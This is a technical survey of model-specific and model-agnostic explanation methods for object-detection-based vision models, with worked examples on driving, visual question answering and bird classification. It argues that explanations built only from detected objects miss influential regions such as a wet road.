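# Model-Agnostic and Model-Specific Explanations for Vision Models Built on Object Detection

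## What is being explained, and the two ways a method can be restricted

An explanation method for a vision model takes a trained model, an image and the model's output for that image, and estimates which parts of the image produced the output. Engineers use these estimates to debug models and check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. The most common kind of explanation is a saliency map, a heat map that scores each image location by its influence on one output. Other methods return a short list of objects with scores, or a counterfactual explanation, an altered version of the image that changes the output in a chosen way.

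Many vision systems first detect objects and then make a decision. A driving system may locate the cars and pedestrians in a camera frame, then use their positions to compute whether to brake. A natural way to explain its decision is in terms of those cars and pedestrians. Such explanations are fast and readable, but they cannot attribute a decision to fog, a wet road or anything else that no box covers. Methods can also be limited by the access they require. Some need access to the model's internal layers, while others need only its inputs and outputs.

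### What the models return

An image classifier returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.90 for "sheep" and 0.06 for "cow". A regressor returns a number, such as an age, a steering angle or a risk score. In both cases an explanation method has a single number to work on. An object detector is more awkward, because it returns a list of boxes around objects, each with class scores. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, point out that saliency methods for classifiers explain one scalar, whereas the position of a detector's box needs explaining as much as its class does. They write each candidate detection as a vector, which in simplified notation is

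$$d = (\mathrm{left}, \mathrm{top}, \mathrm{right}, \mathrm{bottom};\; o;\; p_1, \dots, p_C)$$

The first four numbers are the coordinates of two opposite corners of the box. The objectness score $o$ is the probability that the box contains an object of any class, and the remaining numbers are the probabilities of the $C$ classes. Not every detector includes objectness in its final output.

"Object" has a narrow meaning here. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), which introduced one of the standard detectors, defines objectness as membership of a set of object classes, as opposed to background. PASCAL VOC 2007, one of the paper's benchmarks, has 20 such classes, including cars, cows and sofas. For a detector with those classes, fog is background, even if it matters to later steps.

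### From candidate boxes to detections

Detectors usually generate far more candidates than there are objects. Faster R-CNN places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at each point of a grid over the image, which for a picture of 1000 by 600 pixels comes to roughly 20,000 boxes. Two filters typically bring the number down. A confidence threshold discards candidates with low scores. The survivors still include many near-copies of the same box, and to remove those the software needs a measure of overlap. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), also known as Jaccard overlap:

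$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The numerator is the area boxes $A$ and $B$ share, and the denominator is the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If one 100-pixel square sits 10 pixels to the right of another, they share 9,000 of the 11,000 square pixels they cover, so their IoU is about 0.82. A shift of 20 pixels lowers it to about 0.67.

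Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining candidates. Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for the candidates that their network passes on for classification, so NMS would delete one square from the first pair and none from the second. This leaves about 2,000 regions per image.

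The filters matter for explanation because the final list does not show what they removed. A cyclist may be missing because no candidate box fitted, or because a good candidate fell just below the threshold. Either way, the cyclist becomes a non-object region, a part of the image that no detected box represents.

### Feature maps, receptive fields and detector families

Most detectors begin with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each layer outputs a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers, usually coarser than the image. Each map records how strongly one filter responded at each position. In the last shared layer of Faster R-CNN, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the input.

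The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the input that the value depends on (*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017). The small network that Ren and colleagues use to propose boxes has a receptive field of 171 pixels with one of the two backbone networks they tried and 228 with the other, while their smallest reference boxes are about 128 pixels across. The numbers that describe a small object therefore depend partly on its surroundings, and for the largest boxes, at about 512 pixels, they depend on only part of the object. *On Optimizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Evolutionary Computing* (2018) summarises earlier work in which the central pixels of a receptive field had by far the largest effect, with a roughly Gaussian fall-off towards the edges.

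Detectors differ in how they use the feature maps. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors, of which the YOLO family is the best known, are faster because they skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly at every position of the map. A third family uses transformers, networks built around attention, in which learned weights determine how much each element draws on every other. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which has a fixed number of slots, more than the number of objects in any ordinary image. Each slot outputs either a box with a class or "no object". Training pairs every labelled object with exactly one slot, so DETR needs no NMS. Its slots attend to the whole image, so they have no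 local receptive field like that of a convolution.

Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most CNN-based detectors still rely on NMS to remove duplicates, although their new model has an output branch that works without it. A detector's design can also limit which explanation methods can be used. In their review *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) found that some methods apply only to one-stage or only to two-stage detectors.

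### Explaining a detection, or a decision that depends on detections

Someone debugging a detector will ask why it gave a particular box its class and edges. The explanation then targets one detection vector, which need not be one the detector returned. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues also explain missed objects by specifying the box and class that should have appeared and estimating which parts of the image support them.

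The question changes when the detector is only a component. A detection-based model computes its decision from the output or the region features of an object detector. With $x$ for the image, $D$ for the detector and $g$ for everything after it, the decision is

$$y = g(D(x))$$

If $g$ receives only the finished list of boxes and classes, an analyst can delete a pedestrian from the list, run $g$ again and record how far $y$ moves. This requires no knowledge of how $g$ works, but it can score only objects on the list. If the analyst instead alters the image $x$ and runs the whole system, the result can show that a bank of fog changed the braking decision, since fog changes what the detector returns. The two experiments may use the same algorithm but differ in whether "the model" means $g$ or the entire chain, a distinction that matters when reading papers on detection-based models. In an intermediate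 case, $g$ receives region features rather than finished boxes. These features also carry some information about the surroundings because, as the receptive-field figures show, they can depend on pixels outside the region.

### Access to the model

A model-specific explanation uses a model's gradients, feature maps or attention weights, so it depends on the model's architecture. (A gradient is the rate at which an output changes with an input or internal value.) A model-agnostic explanation uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*. They add that model-specific methods can be computationally efficient but may need modification for detectors or transformers, while model-agnostic methods apply more broadly but can require a lot of computation and be sensitive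 to how the analyst masks the image.

Model-specific methods vary considerably in what they require of a network, as class activation mapping (CAM) and its successors show. CAM adds up the feature maps of a late layer, weighting each with a value from the classifier's last layer, so it works only for networks that end in one particular arrangement of layers. Grad-CAM replaces those weights with averaged gradients, which extends the idea to many more CNNs. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is "gradient-free". It uses each feature map as a mask on the image and takes the map's weight from the resulting class score. It is still not model-agnostic, because it needs access to the feature maps.

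*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), by contrast, needs no internal values. It runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each mask by the class probability the model gave that copy. Masking is a perturbation, a change made to the input to see how the output changes. LIME, an older method, also perturbs the image, but it switches whole segments on and off and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

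The label "black-box" does not reliably indicate whether a method needs access to a model's internals. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 paper on meaningful perturbations has "black boxes" in its title, and Dabkowski and Gal's paper on real-time saliency has "black box classifiers", yet both methods find their masks by gradient descent through the model. Petsiuk and colleagues note this discrepancy in a footnote to their D-RISE paper, which adapts RISE's masking to detectors, and adopt a stricter sense that rules out any access to internal parameters. Usage is still inconsistent. Bent and colleagues classify Fong and Vedaldi's work among methods that rely on inputs and outputs alone, which is true of perturbation in general but not of that algorithm. In other papers, the phrase describes the model rather than the method. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compares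 LIME and RISE with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, both of which need gradients, and Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad call deep networks black boxes simply because their structure is opaque. Someone who can reach a detector only through a company's web interface needs a method that is black-box in the strict sense.

### The units of an explanation

A method can also be restricted in its units, the smallest parts of an image that it scores. These can be pixels, segments or objects. An explanation is object-based if its units are detected objects. Units and access to the model vary independently. This gives four combinations, because a method can be model-agnostic or model-specific, and in either case object-based or not.

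| | Only detected objects can receive a score | Any part of the image can receive a score |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs the model's internals** | Attention weights between the object slots of DETR (Carion and colleagues) | Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by gradients (Wang and colleagues) |
| **Needs only inputs and outputs** | Removing one detected animal at a time from a photograph and recording the change in output (a form of the removal test in Bent and colleagues) | RISE, which masks random regions (Petsiuk and colleagues) |

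The methods in the top right and bottom left cells each face only one restriction. Grad-CAM needs gradients and feature maps, but it can place its highest score on the sky. The animal-removal test runs on any model, including one behind a web interface, but if the classifier relies on the snow around the animal, the test's scores cannot show this. The test would therefore mislead anyone who reads "model-agnostic" as "unbiased about what matters in the image". The attention weights in the top left cell face both restrictions, and Bent and colleagues caution that raw attention weights are not necessarily a faithful account of what caused an output.

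The size of the units is separate from how much of the image they cover, as LIME illustrates. Its segments, called superpixels, are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that together tile the whole image, so sky and road surface can receive scores, and LIME belongs in the right-hand column. But each superpixel receives only one score, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not capture the correct regions. Grad-CAM is coarse for another reason, since its raw map has only as many cells as the feature map it comes from. Coarse units make an explanation less precise, whereas units that cover only the objects exclude the rest of the image from it.

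### How researchers score explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. Bent and colleagues distinguish it from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. A heat map that traces the outline of a whale is plausible, but it may be unfaithful if the model responded to the texture of the water.

The pointing game compares a saliency map with human labels. In the original version, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), the examiner picks an object category present in the image and finds the highest point of the map for that category. If the point lies on a labelled object of the category it is a hit, and otherwise a miss. For each category $c$,

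$$\mathrm{Acc}_c = \frac{\mathrm{Hits}_c}{\mathrm{Hits}_c + \mathrm{Misses}_c}$$

and the overall score is the mean over categories. The original test allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the labelled region, to be fair to coarse maps. It also reported a harder subset of images, in which the objects of the category cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present, because a large object in the middle is hard to miss. For detectors, *G-CAME* (2023) first selects the predicted box that best matches the labelled one and then checks the peak of its map in the same way.

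Only the peak counts in the pointing game, so a map with one lucky maximum and noise everywhere else can score a hit. The energy-based pointing game, which Wang and colleagues introduced, uses the whole map. If $L_{ij}$ is the score at location $(i,j)$ and $B$ is the labelled box, the measure is the share of the total score that falls inside the box, in the form that *SS-CAM* (2020) prints:

$$\mathrm{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j)\notin B} L_{ij}}$$

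Both versions score a map higher when it agrees with a box drawn by a person, so a map loses points if it correctly shows that the model used the road to classify an image as "car". They measure localisation, and are evidence of faithfulness only where the model relies on the object itself.

Insertion and deletion do without human labels. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the pair in the RISE paper. Deletion removes pixels in order of their score, highest first, and tracks the probability of the class. If the explanation found the pixels that matter, the probability collapses early. Insertion begins with an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and here a good explanation makes the probability rise early. Let $M_s$ be a mask that equals 1 on the $s$ highest-scoring pixels and 0 elsewhere, let $f_y$ be the model's probability for class $y$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the images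 that fill the gaps. Over $S$ steps,

$$\mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_y\big(M_s \odot x + (1-M_s)\odot a\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_y\big((1-M_s) \odot x + M_s\odot b\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each score is an average probability, in effect the area under a curve, and lies between 0 and 1. High is good for insertion and low is good for deletion. Suppose an examiner deletes an image in four equal steps and the probability falls to 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The deletion score is 0.15. A worse ranking of the same pixels might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, for a score of 0.55.

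The formulas leave some settings open, and scores from papers that use different settings are not directly comparable. $S$ is typically the total number of pixels, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) cites studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. For the filling, Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred copy of the image for insertion and a constant value for deletion, whereas Wang and colleagues set pixels to zero or one in steps of 1% of the image.

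The tests also require a class probability. A regressor doesn't output one, so the evaluator must measure something else, such as the distance between the new output and the original. For detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues measure how closely the best-matching box in the altered image resembles the original detection in both position and class.

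## Explanations made of detected objects

An object-based explanation of a braking decision might list a pedestrian with a score of 0.7, a van with 0.2 and a parked car with 0.1. Most systems produce such a list in four steps:

1. An object detector returns boxes for the image.
2. The model computes its decision.
3. The explanation method gives each object a score for its influence on the decision.
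4. The display shows the few objects with the highest scores.

Methods differ mostly in how they score the objects. Reading the attention weights that some models already produce takes the least compute. Another option is to remove each object in turn and run the model again. Shapley values extend this to removing combinations of objects. Some models need no separate scoring step because they output reasons with the decision or compute the decision from scored regions.

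### Attention over region features

Attention weights became a common source of object scores through visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. Earlier models usually split the feature map into a uniform grid and learned how much weight to give each cell. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) replaced the cells with detected regions. They call the choice of regions "bottom-up" because it depends on the image alone, and the weighting "top-down" because it depends on the question.

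Their detector is Faster R-CNN, which they trained on Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images with labelled objects and attributes. They apply non-maximum suppression separately for each class, then keep every region in which at least one class probability exceeds a threshold. For each region $i$ they average the convolutional features over its area, which gives a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. The question becomes a vector $q$, and the model computes

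$$a_i = w^\top f([v_i, q]), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \hat v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

where $f$ is a small learned layer and $w$ a learned vector. The later layers combine the weighted average $\hat v$ with the question and score a fixed set of candidate answers. This system came first in the 2017 VQA Challenge with an accuracy of 70.3%.

An explanation displays the regions with the largest $\alpha_i$. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the weights. But $\alpha_i$ is the region's weight in the average, which can differ greatly from its contribution to the answer. Suppose the score for "yes" were a weighted sum over regions. A region with weight 0.7 whose vector is worth 0.1 to "yes" contributes 0.07, while a region with weight 0.3 whose vector is worth 2.0 contributes 0.60. The display would rank the first region higher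 even though the second contributes more. In the real model the later layers are nonlinear, so the contributions do not separate this neatly. The weights are also always positive and sum to one, so they cannot show that a region is evidence against the answer, and some region gets a high weight even when none is relevant.

The object names in the display can also mislead. Anderson and colleagues discard the detector's predicted labels and pass only the feature vectors to the part of the model that answers the question. If the display shows "dog" beside a box, that word is the detector's label, which the answering part did not receive.

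The success of region features seemed to show that objects were the right units for the model itself. Jiang, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering*, tested this by extracting a plain grid of features, without any boxes, from the same layer of the same detector. On a held-out part of the VQA 2.0 benchmark, accuracy was 64.29% with region features, 63.64% with the grid, and 60.76% with features from a network trained only on ImageNet classification. Changing the detector's training so that each grid vector carried more of the information about its location raised the grid's accuracy to 64.37%. It also lowered the detector's average precision from 4.07 to 2.90, so the improvement in answers evidently did not come from better boxes.

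Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the earlier gain to the Visual Genome annotations and high-resolution input. Their comparison shows that a model can answer equally well without splitting the image into objects at the time of the decision. Object labels may still be useful, because the grid model learned from labelled boxes during pre-training. The grid model was also much faster, at 18 milliseconds per image against 889, because selecting regions and computing their features took up 98.3% of the region model's running time. An object-based explanation is therefore fast only when the system needs the detector anyway. For question answering, the argument for using regions is that their attention maps are easier to read. Jiang and colleagues found that these maps tend to cover object-like areas, which are easier to name than grid cells.

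### Removing an object and running the model again

Removal measures what attention weights only suggest. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used it to find the road user that made a driver stop. Their model takes about one second of video and outputs confidence scores for two behaviours, Go and Stop, where Stop also covers yielding and swerving around an obstacle. When the driver stops, the procedure runs as follows:

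1. Detect every object and track it from frame to frame.
2. Pick one object, mask its box in every frame and delete it from the list of objects.
3. Run the same model on the altered input and record the Go score.
4. Restore the object and repeat with the next one.
5. Return the object whose removal produced the highest Go score.

The masking uses partial convolutions, layers that take a mask along with the image and compute their output from the unmasked pixels. The published version therefore works with only one kind of architecture. Li and colleagues also tried blanking the box in the image itself, which can be done with any model. In a version of the model without separate object features, blanking worked better for parked cars and congestion but worse for crossing vehicles and pedestrians.

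The only training labels were Go and Stop, so nobody had to mark which object mattered. To accustom the model to missing objects, the researchers removed a random object from Go clips and kept the label, reasoning that a driver who was not reacting to anything would also have driven on without that object. They could not do the same for Stop clips, because if a driver is waiting behind a car at a red light, removing the car does not mean the driver would go.

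The data came from the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which has 104 hours of ordinary driving with labelled causes for stops and deviations. The researchers used four of its six causes: congestion, crossing vehicles, crossing pedestrians and parked vehicles. They left out stop signs and red lights and assumed that every cause was a vehicle or a pedestrian. The test set has 630 frames in which annotators had drawn a box around the object responsible.

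*DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021) kept the removal procedure but rebuilt the driving model. The new model takes a clip of about 6.7 seconds and builds two graphs, one linking the driver's car to road users and one linking it to "stuff" such as lane markings, crosswalks, traffic lights and the road. *DROID* trained a single model for all four situations, whereas the 2020 paper trained four, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

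The table gives mean accuracy in percent over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A prediction counts as correct at a given threshold if its IoU with the annotated box exceeds that threshold, so the measure penalises loose boxes as well as wrong objects.

| | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test frames | 311 | 84 | 136 | 99 |
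| Random detected object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 2020, highest object attention | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| 2020, pixel attention followed by removal | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| 2020, object removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |
| 2021, highest object attention | 25.0 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 57.4 |
| 2021, object removal | 32.5 | 12.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

The 2021 rows compare attention with removal more cleanly, because both scores come from the same trained model. Li and colleagues conclude that removal is significantly better in all four situations, but the frame counts support this for only two. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, removal found the annotated object in about 115 crossing-vehicle frames, compared with 88 for attention, and in 48 parked-vehicle frames, compared with 30. The counts for removal and attention were 13 and 11 for pedestrians, and 66 and 65 for congestion.

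Like the pointing game, these figures measure agreement with human labels, so a faithful explanation can score badly. For each stop, annotators had boxed the closest object of the category that the dataset gave as the cause. One of DROID's experiments suggests that the model also relied on things other than these objects. The researchers trained versions of the model with only one of the two graphs and measured perplexity, an error measure for the predicted response. Perplexity was lower with only the "stuff" graph (0.74) than with only the road-user graph (0.80), and lowest with both (0.69). Lane markings and traffic lights evidently helped to predict stops, but they can never appear in the explanation because the removal step covers only road users.

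Removing one object at a time also works poorly for groups. In the 2020 paper, when several pedestrians were crossing together, the method gave them all high scores. The researchers pointed out that these scores looked right but were wrong, since the car should still have stopped if any one pedestrian had been absent. They suspected that the partial convolutions had also weakened the features of the people next to the masked one. When they filled in each pedestrian with background and ran the model without partial convolutions, every pedestrian's score fell. The lower scores were correct for single removals but explain the decision poorly, because they make everyone in the group seem unimportant.

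### Removal tests on driving models that explain themselves

Vision-language-action models, a newer type of driving model, generate text about the scene and then a trajectory for the car. The text often names an object, as in "slow down for the pedestrian", so it resembles an object-based explanation written by the model itself. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) checked such statements by erasing the named object from the camera images and rerunning the model.

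The researchers used three models, AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, and a validation set of 349 real driving events. From each model's text they extracted the phrase for the key object. A detector that accepts free text located the object, a segmentation model outlined it, and people corrected the outlines by hand. To choose a program for erasing the objects, the researchers had five annotators rate the edits of three candidates on a five-point scale. ObjectClear had the highest average, 4.61 against 3.65 and 3.40, partly because it also removes shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded any edit that left a clue to the erased object, such as the glow of a vehicle's tail light. This left 104 object instances for AutoVLA, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 157 for Alpamayo-1.5.

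After the removal, the text did not cite the missing object in any of the cases, but the trajectory did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the text changed to "nudge left" because of another vehicle, while the trajectory stayed about the same. These findings come from manual inspection, and the paper gives no rate for such mismatches.

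It does give numbers for two related tests. In the first, the researchers left the images alone, edited the model's text and measured how far the trajectory moved, subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the text to state a different decision had the largest effect, but this was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the trajectory more than changing its meaning did. Averaged over these two models, the effects were 15.65% and 3.26% of the effect of blanking the cameras, respectively.

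The other test compared the direction in the text with the side on which the unedited trajectory ended. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. They matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about as often as expected by chance. An object name in the text of the two Alpamayo models is therefore weak evidence about what influenced the car's path. In the removal test, Manalu and colleagues erased only objects that the model had named, so the test would miss an influential object that the text never mentioned.

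*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines which objects matter by the effect of removing them. An entity is "active" if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A "dormant" entity has no influence now but could gain it within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. A "distractor" is visible but irrelevant, like a car parked out of the way. The benchmark's questions describe a change to the scene in words, for example asking whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. It has 7,285 such questions and 1,000 reference trajectories, drawn from 850 scenes.

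The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four models scored below chance. Accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to trajectory prediction error in the original scenes (a correlation of −0.1). The ten driving models were on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate on active entities than on distractors, which Chembu and colleagues interpret as a tendency to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as relevant. Three general-purpose models showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy 6.5 points higher on distractors.

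The same difficulty arose in building the benchmark. A language model drafted the causal labels, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid drafts. Most corrections changed an entity's causal status, usually from cause to distractor. Judging by eye which object caused a decision is evidently unreliable, which is a good reason to rerun the model instead.

### Shapley values over objects

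Removing one object at a time can fail to reveal which objects matter, as with the group of pedestrians. When two objects are each sufficient for a decision, removing either one changes almost nothing. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, address this by measuring each object's effect when it is added to every possible combination of the others.

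Let $N$ be the set of $n$ detected objects and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the objects in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when object $i$ is added to the objects in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the objects in $S$ come before $i$ if all $n$ objects are added in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the effect of adding object $i$, averaged over all possible orders.

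Take a scene with a pedestrian and a cyclist, and suppose the model gives these probabilities of braking:

| Objects present | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.90 |
| Cyclist only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Removing the pedestrian from the full scene lowers the probability by 0.15, and removing the cyclist lowers it by 0.05. By that measure neither matters much, although together they raise the probability by 0.85. With two objects there are two orders of arrival, each with weight one half:

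$$\phi_{\text{ped}} = \tfrac12(0.90-0.10) + \tfrac12(0.95-0.80) = 0.475$$

$$\phi_{\text{cyc}} = \tfrac12(0.80-0.10) + \tfrac12(0.95-0.90) = 0.375$$

The two values add up to 0.85, the difference in output between the scene with both objects and the scene with neither. With any number of objects, the values add up to the difference between the output with all of them and the output with none. An object that never changes the output gets zero, and two objects with identical effects get equal values.

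The remaining 0.10 is the output without any objects, and no object receives credit for it. If a system counts only road users as objects, this baseline, $v(\emptyset)$, could be close to 1 at a red light. The Shapley values would then all be small, and an analyst who saw the high baseline would know to look for a cause other than the road users. A display that shows only the ranked objects leaves the baseline out.

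Exact values take a lot of computation because they require the output for all $2^n$ combinations of objects. DROID keeps up to 20 objects per frame and needs about 0.15 seconds per run. With 20 objects, removing each one once would take about three seconds, while running all 1,048,576 combinations would take about 44 hours. In practice, software samples random orders of arrival and averages the effects to get an estimate, which becomes more accurate with more runs. Computing time also falls sharply if the later part of the system accepts a plain list of objects, since the detector then runs only once.

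Shapley values also have every problem that comes with removing objects. Some combinations produce scenes very different from the original image, such as a busy junction with all but one car erased. If the erasing leaves traces, or the model behaves oddly on nearly empty streets, those effects affect the average.

### Models that learn to output reasons

A developer can also train the model to output a reason together with its decision, instead of scoring objects afterwards. For *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) chose 22,924 short driving clips of busy scenes, with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. They had crowd workers label the clips with four possible actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green". A clip could have several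 correct actions.

In their model, Faster R-CNN proposes objects and a learned selector keeps the ten with the highest scores. The model combines their features with features of the whole scene and predicts actions and reasons together. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda \mathcal{L}_E$$

where $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the error on the actions, $\mathcal{L}_E$ the error on the reasons, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasons count. With $\lambda = 0$ the model reached an F1 score of 0.675 on the actions (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1). With $\lambda = 1$ it reached 0.734, so learning the reasons also improved the decisions.

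Xu and colleagues use "object" unusually broadly, to mean anything a vision system can detect or recognise, including events, and give an open lane as an example. Their list of reasons includes "road is clear", "no lane on the left" and "solid line on the right". It can therefore express some of what explanations made of detected boxes leave out, but only if someone thought to add the relevant reason.

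The experiments support this wider view. With only the detected objects' features, the model scored 0.605 on actions and 0.351 on reasons. With only whole-scene features, it scored 0.704 and 0.419. The full model scored 0.734 and 0.422. Adding the selected objects to the whole-scene features therefore raised the action score by 0.030 but the reason score by only 0.003, even though the display shows those objects next to the reasons as if they supported them.

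Another limit of all training of this kind is that a high score shows only that the model has learned to reproduce the reasons people gave. It does not show that the stated reason played any part in producing the action, as the mismatches in Alpamayo-1.5 illustrate. Xu and colleagues did not test this link by removing an object and checking whether the action and the reason changed together.

### Decisions built from named segments

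*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) goes further and computes the decision from the scores that the explanation displays. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, picks the concepts most relevant to the image from a vocabulary of concepts in words. GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts text, draws boxes for these concepts, and SAM, a segmentation model, turns each box into a precisely outlined segment. The classifier then encodes each segment separately, with the rest of the image masked out, so a segment's features carry much less information about its surroundings than the pooled region features of Anderson and colleagues do.

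For each segment $i$ and class $y$, the model computes an attention weight $\alpha_{i,y}$ and a class score $g_{i,y}$ based on the concepts in the segment. The total score for the class is

$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y}$$

Each product is exactly what one segment added to the result, except for a constant class offset, which the display omits. This corrects the main defect of plain attention weights, which don't measure how much each region contributes to the answer.

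Even so, a segment's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose two segments have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 2 and 1. They contribute 1.2 and 0.4, for a total of 1.6. If the first segment is removed, the second takes the full weight and the total falls to 1.0, a drop of 0.6 rather than 1.2. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore also ran deletion and insertion tests with whole segments on a dataset of bird photographs. They report that the model's ranking matched or beat the best alternative rankings they tried.

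They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds in a way that can lead a classifier to rely on the background. Their classifier was 72.0% accurate on its worst group of images, compared with 65.1% for the best comparable concept-based model on its own worst group. Some methods without readable concepts did better than both. Because GroundingDINO takes text, the vocabulary could in principle include "water" or "snow" as well as objects. But the preprocessing discards any mask that covers more than a set fraction of the image, which can exclude the large backgrounds that mislead a classifier.

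### What objects offer as units

A frame has far fewer objects than pixels. Frames in the dataset of Xu and colleagues have 921,600 pixels each, while twenty boxes are enough for most frames in DROID. An engineer can therefore remove each object in turn and get a complete set of results without random sampling or choosing a patch size.

Detected objects also have names, which makes explanations that use them easier to dispute. In one failure from the 2020 driving study, the car was about to turn right and had stopped for another vehicle, but the method picked a white pickup truck. The researchers could see at once that this was the wrong vehicle, and they traced the error to the model's wrong prediction of where the driver was going. A diffuse heat map over the same junction would have made the error harder to diagnose.

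Other people can check the removal of an object. A street with one pedestrian fewer is a scene that a camera could have recorded, which is rarely true of a street partly covered by a grey square. Reviewers can inspect the edited image for leftover shadows, as Manalu and colleagues did, and another laboratory can repeat the removal on the same frames.

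## Why object-based explanations miss the rest of the image

Detected objects are convenient units of explanation because the list is short, but that list also limits what an explanation can report. Attention weights, removal tests and Shapley values each produce one number per detected object, so a region outside every box gets none, however strongly the model relied on it. More samples or a better scoring rule cannot fix this, because the region is excluded before scoring begins.

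### A worked example with a wet road

A hypothetical driving model outputs a braking score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.10 when the whole image is masked. Revealing the pedestrian adds 0.20, the car 0.10 and the wet road surface 0.40, whatever else is visible, so the complete image scores 0.80.

| | Adds to the score | True share of the rise | Share on display after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
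| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 29% | 67% |
| Car | 0.10 | 14% | 33% |
| Wet road | 0.40 | 57% | none |

The detector has no class for road surfaces, so the explanation lists only the pedestrian and the car. Their scores of 0.20 and 0.10 are correct, and they account for 0.30 of the 0.70 rise, or 43%. When the display rescales them to add up to 100%, the pedestrian appears to explain 67% of the decision although its true share is 29%, and the engineer cannot see that the road mattered most.

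Such rescaling is easy to find. The attention weights of Anderson and colleagues sum to one by design, and the contributions in the sample explanations printed by Eisenberg and colleagues sum to one within each image. Unscaled scores are safer, but readers can see the gap only if the display also gives two other scores. In the example, the score is 0.10 for the fully masked image and 0.50 with both objects removed and the road left in place, and no object explains the 0.40 difference.

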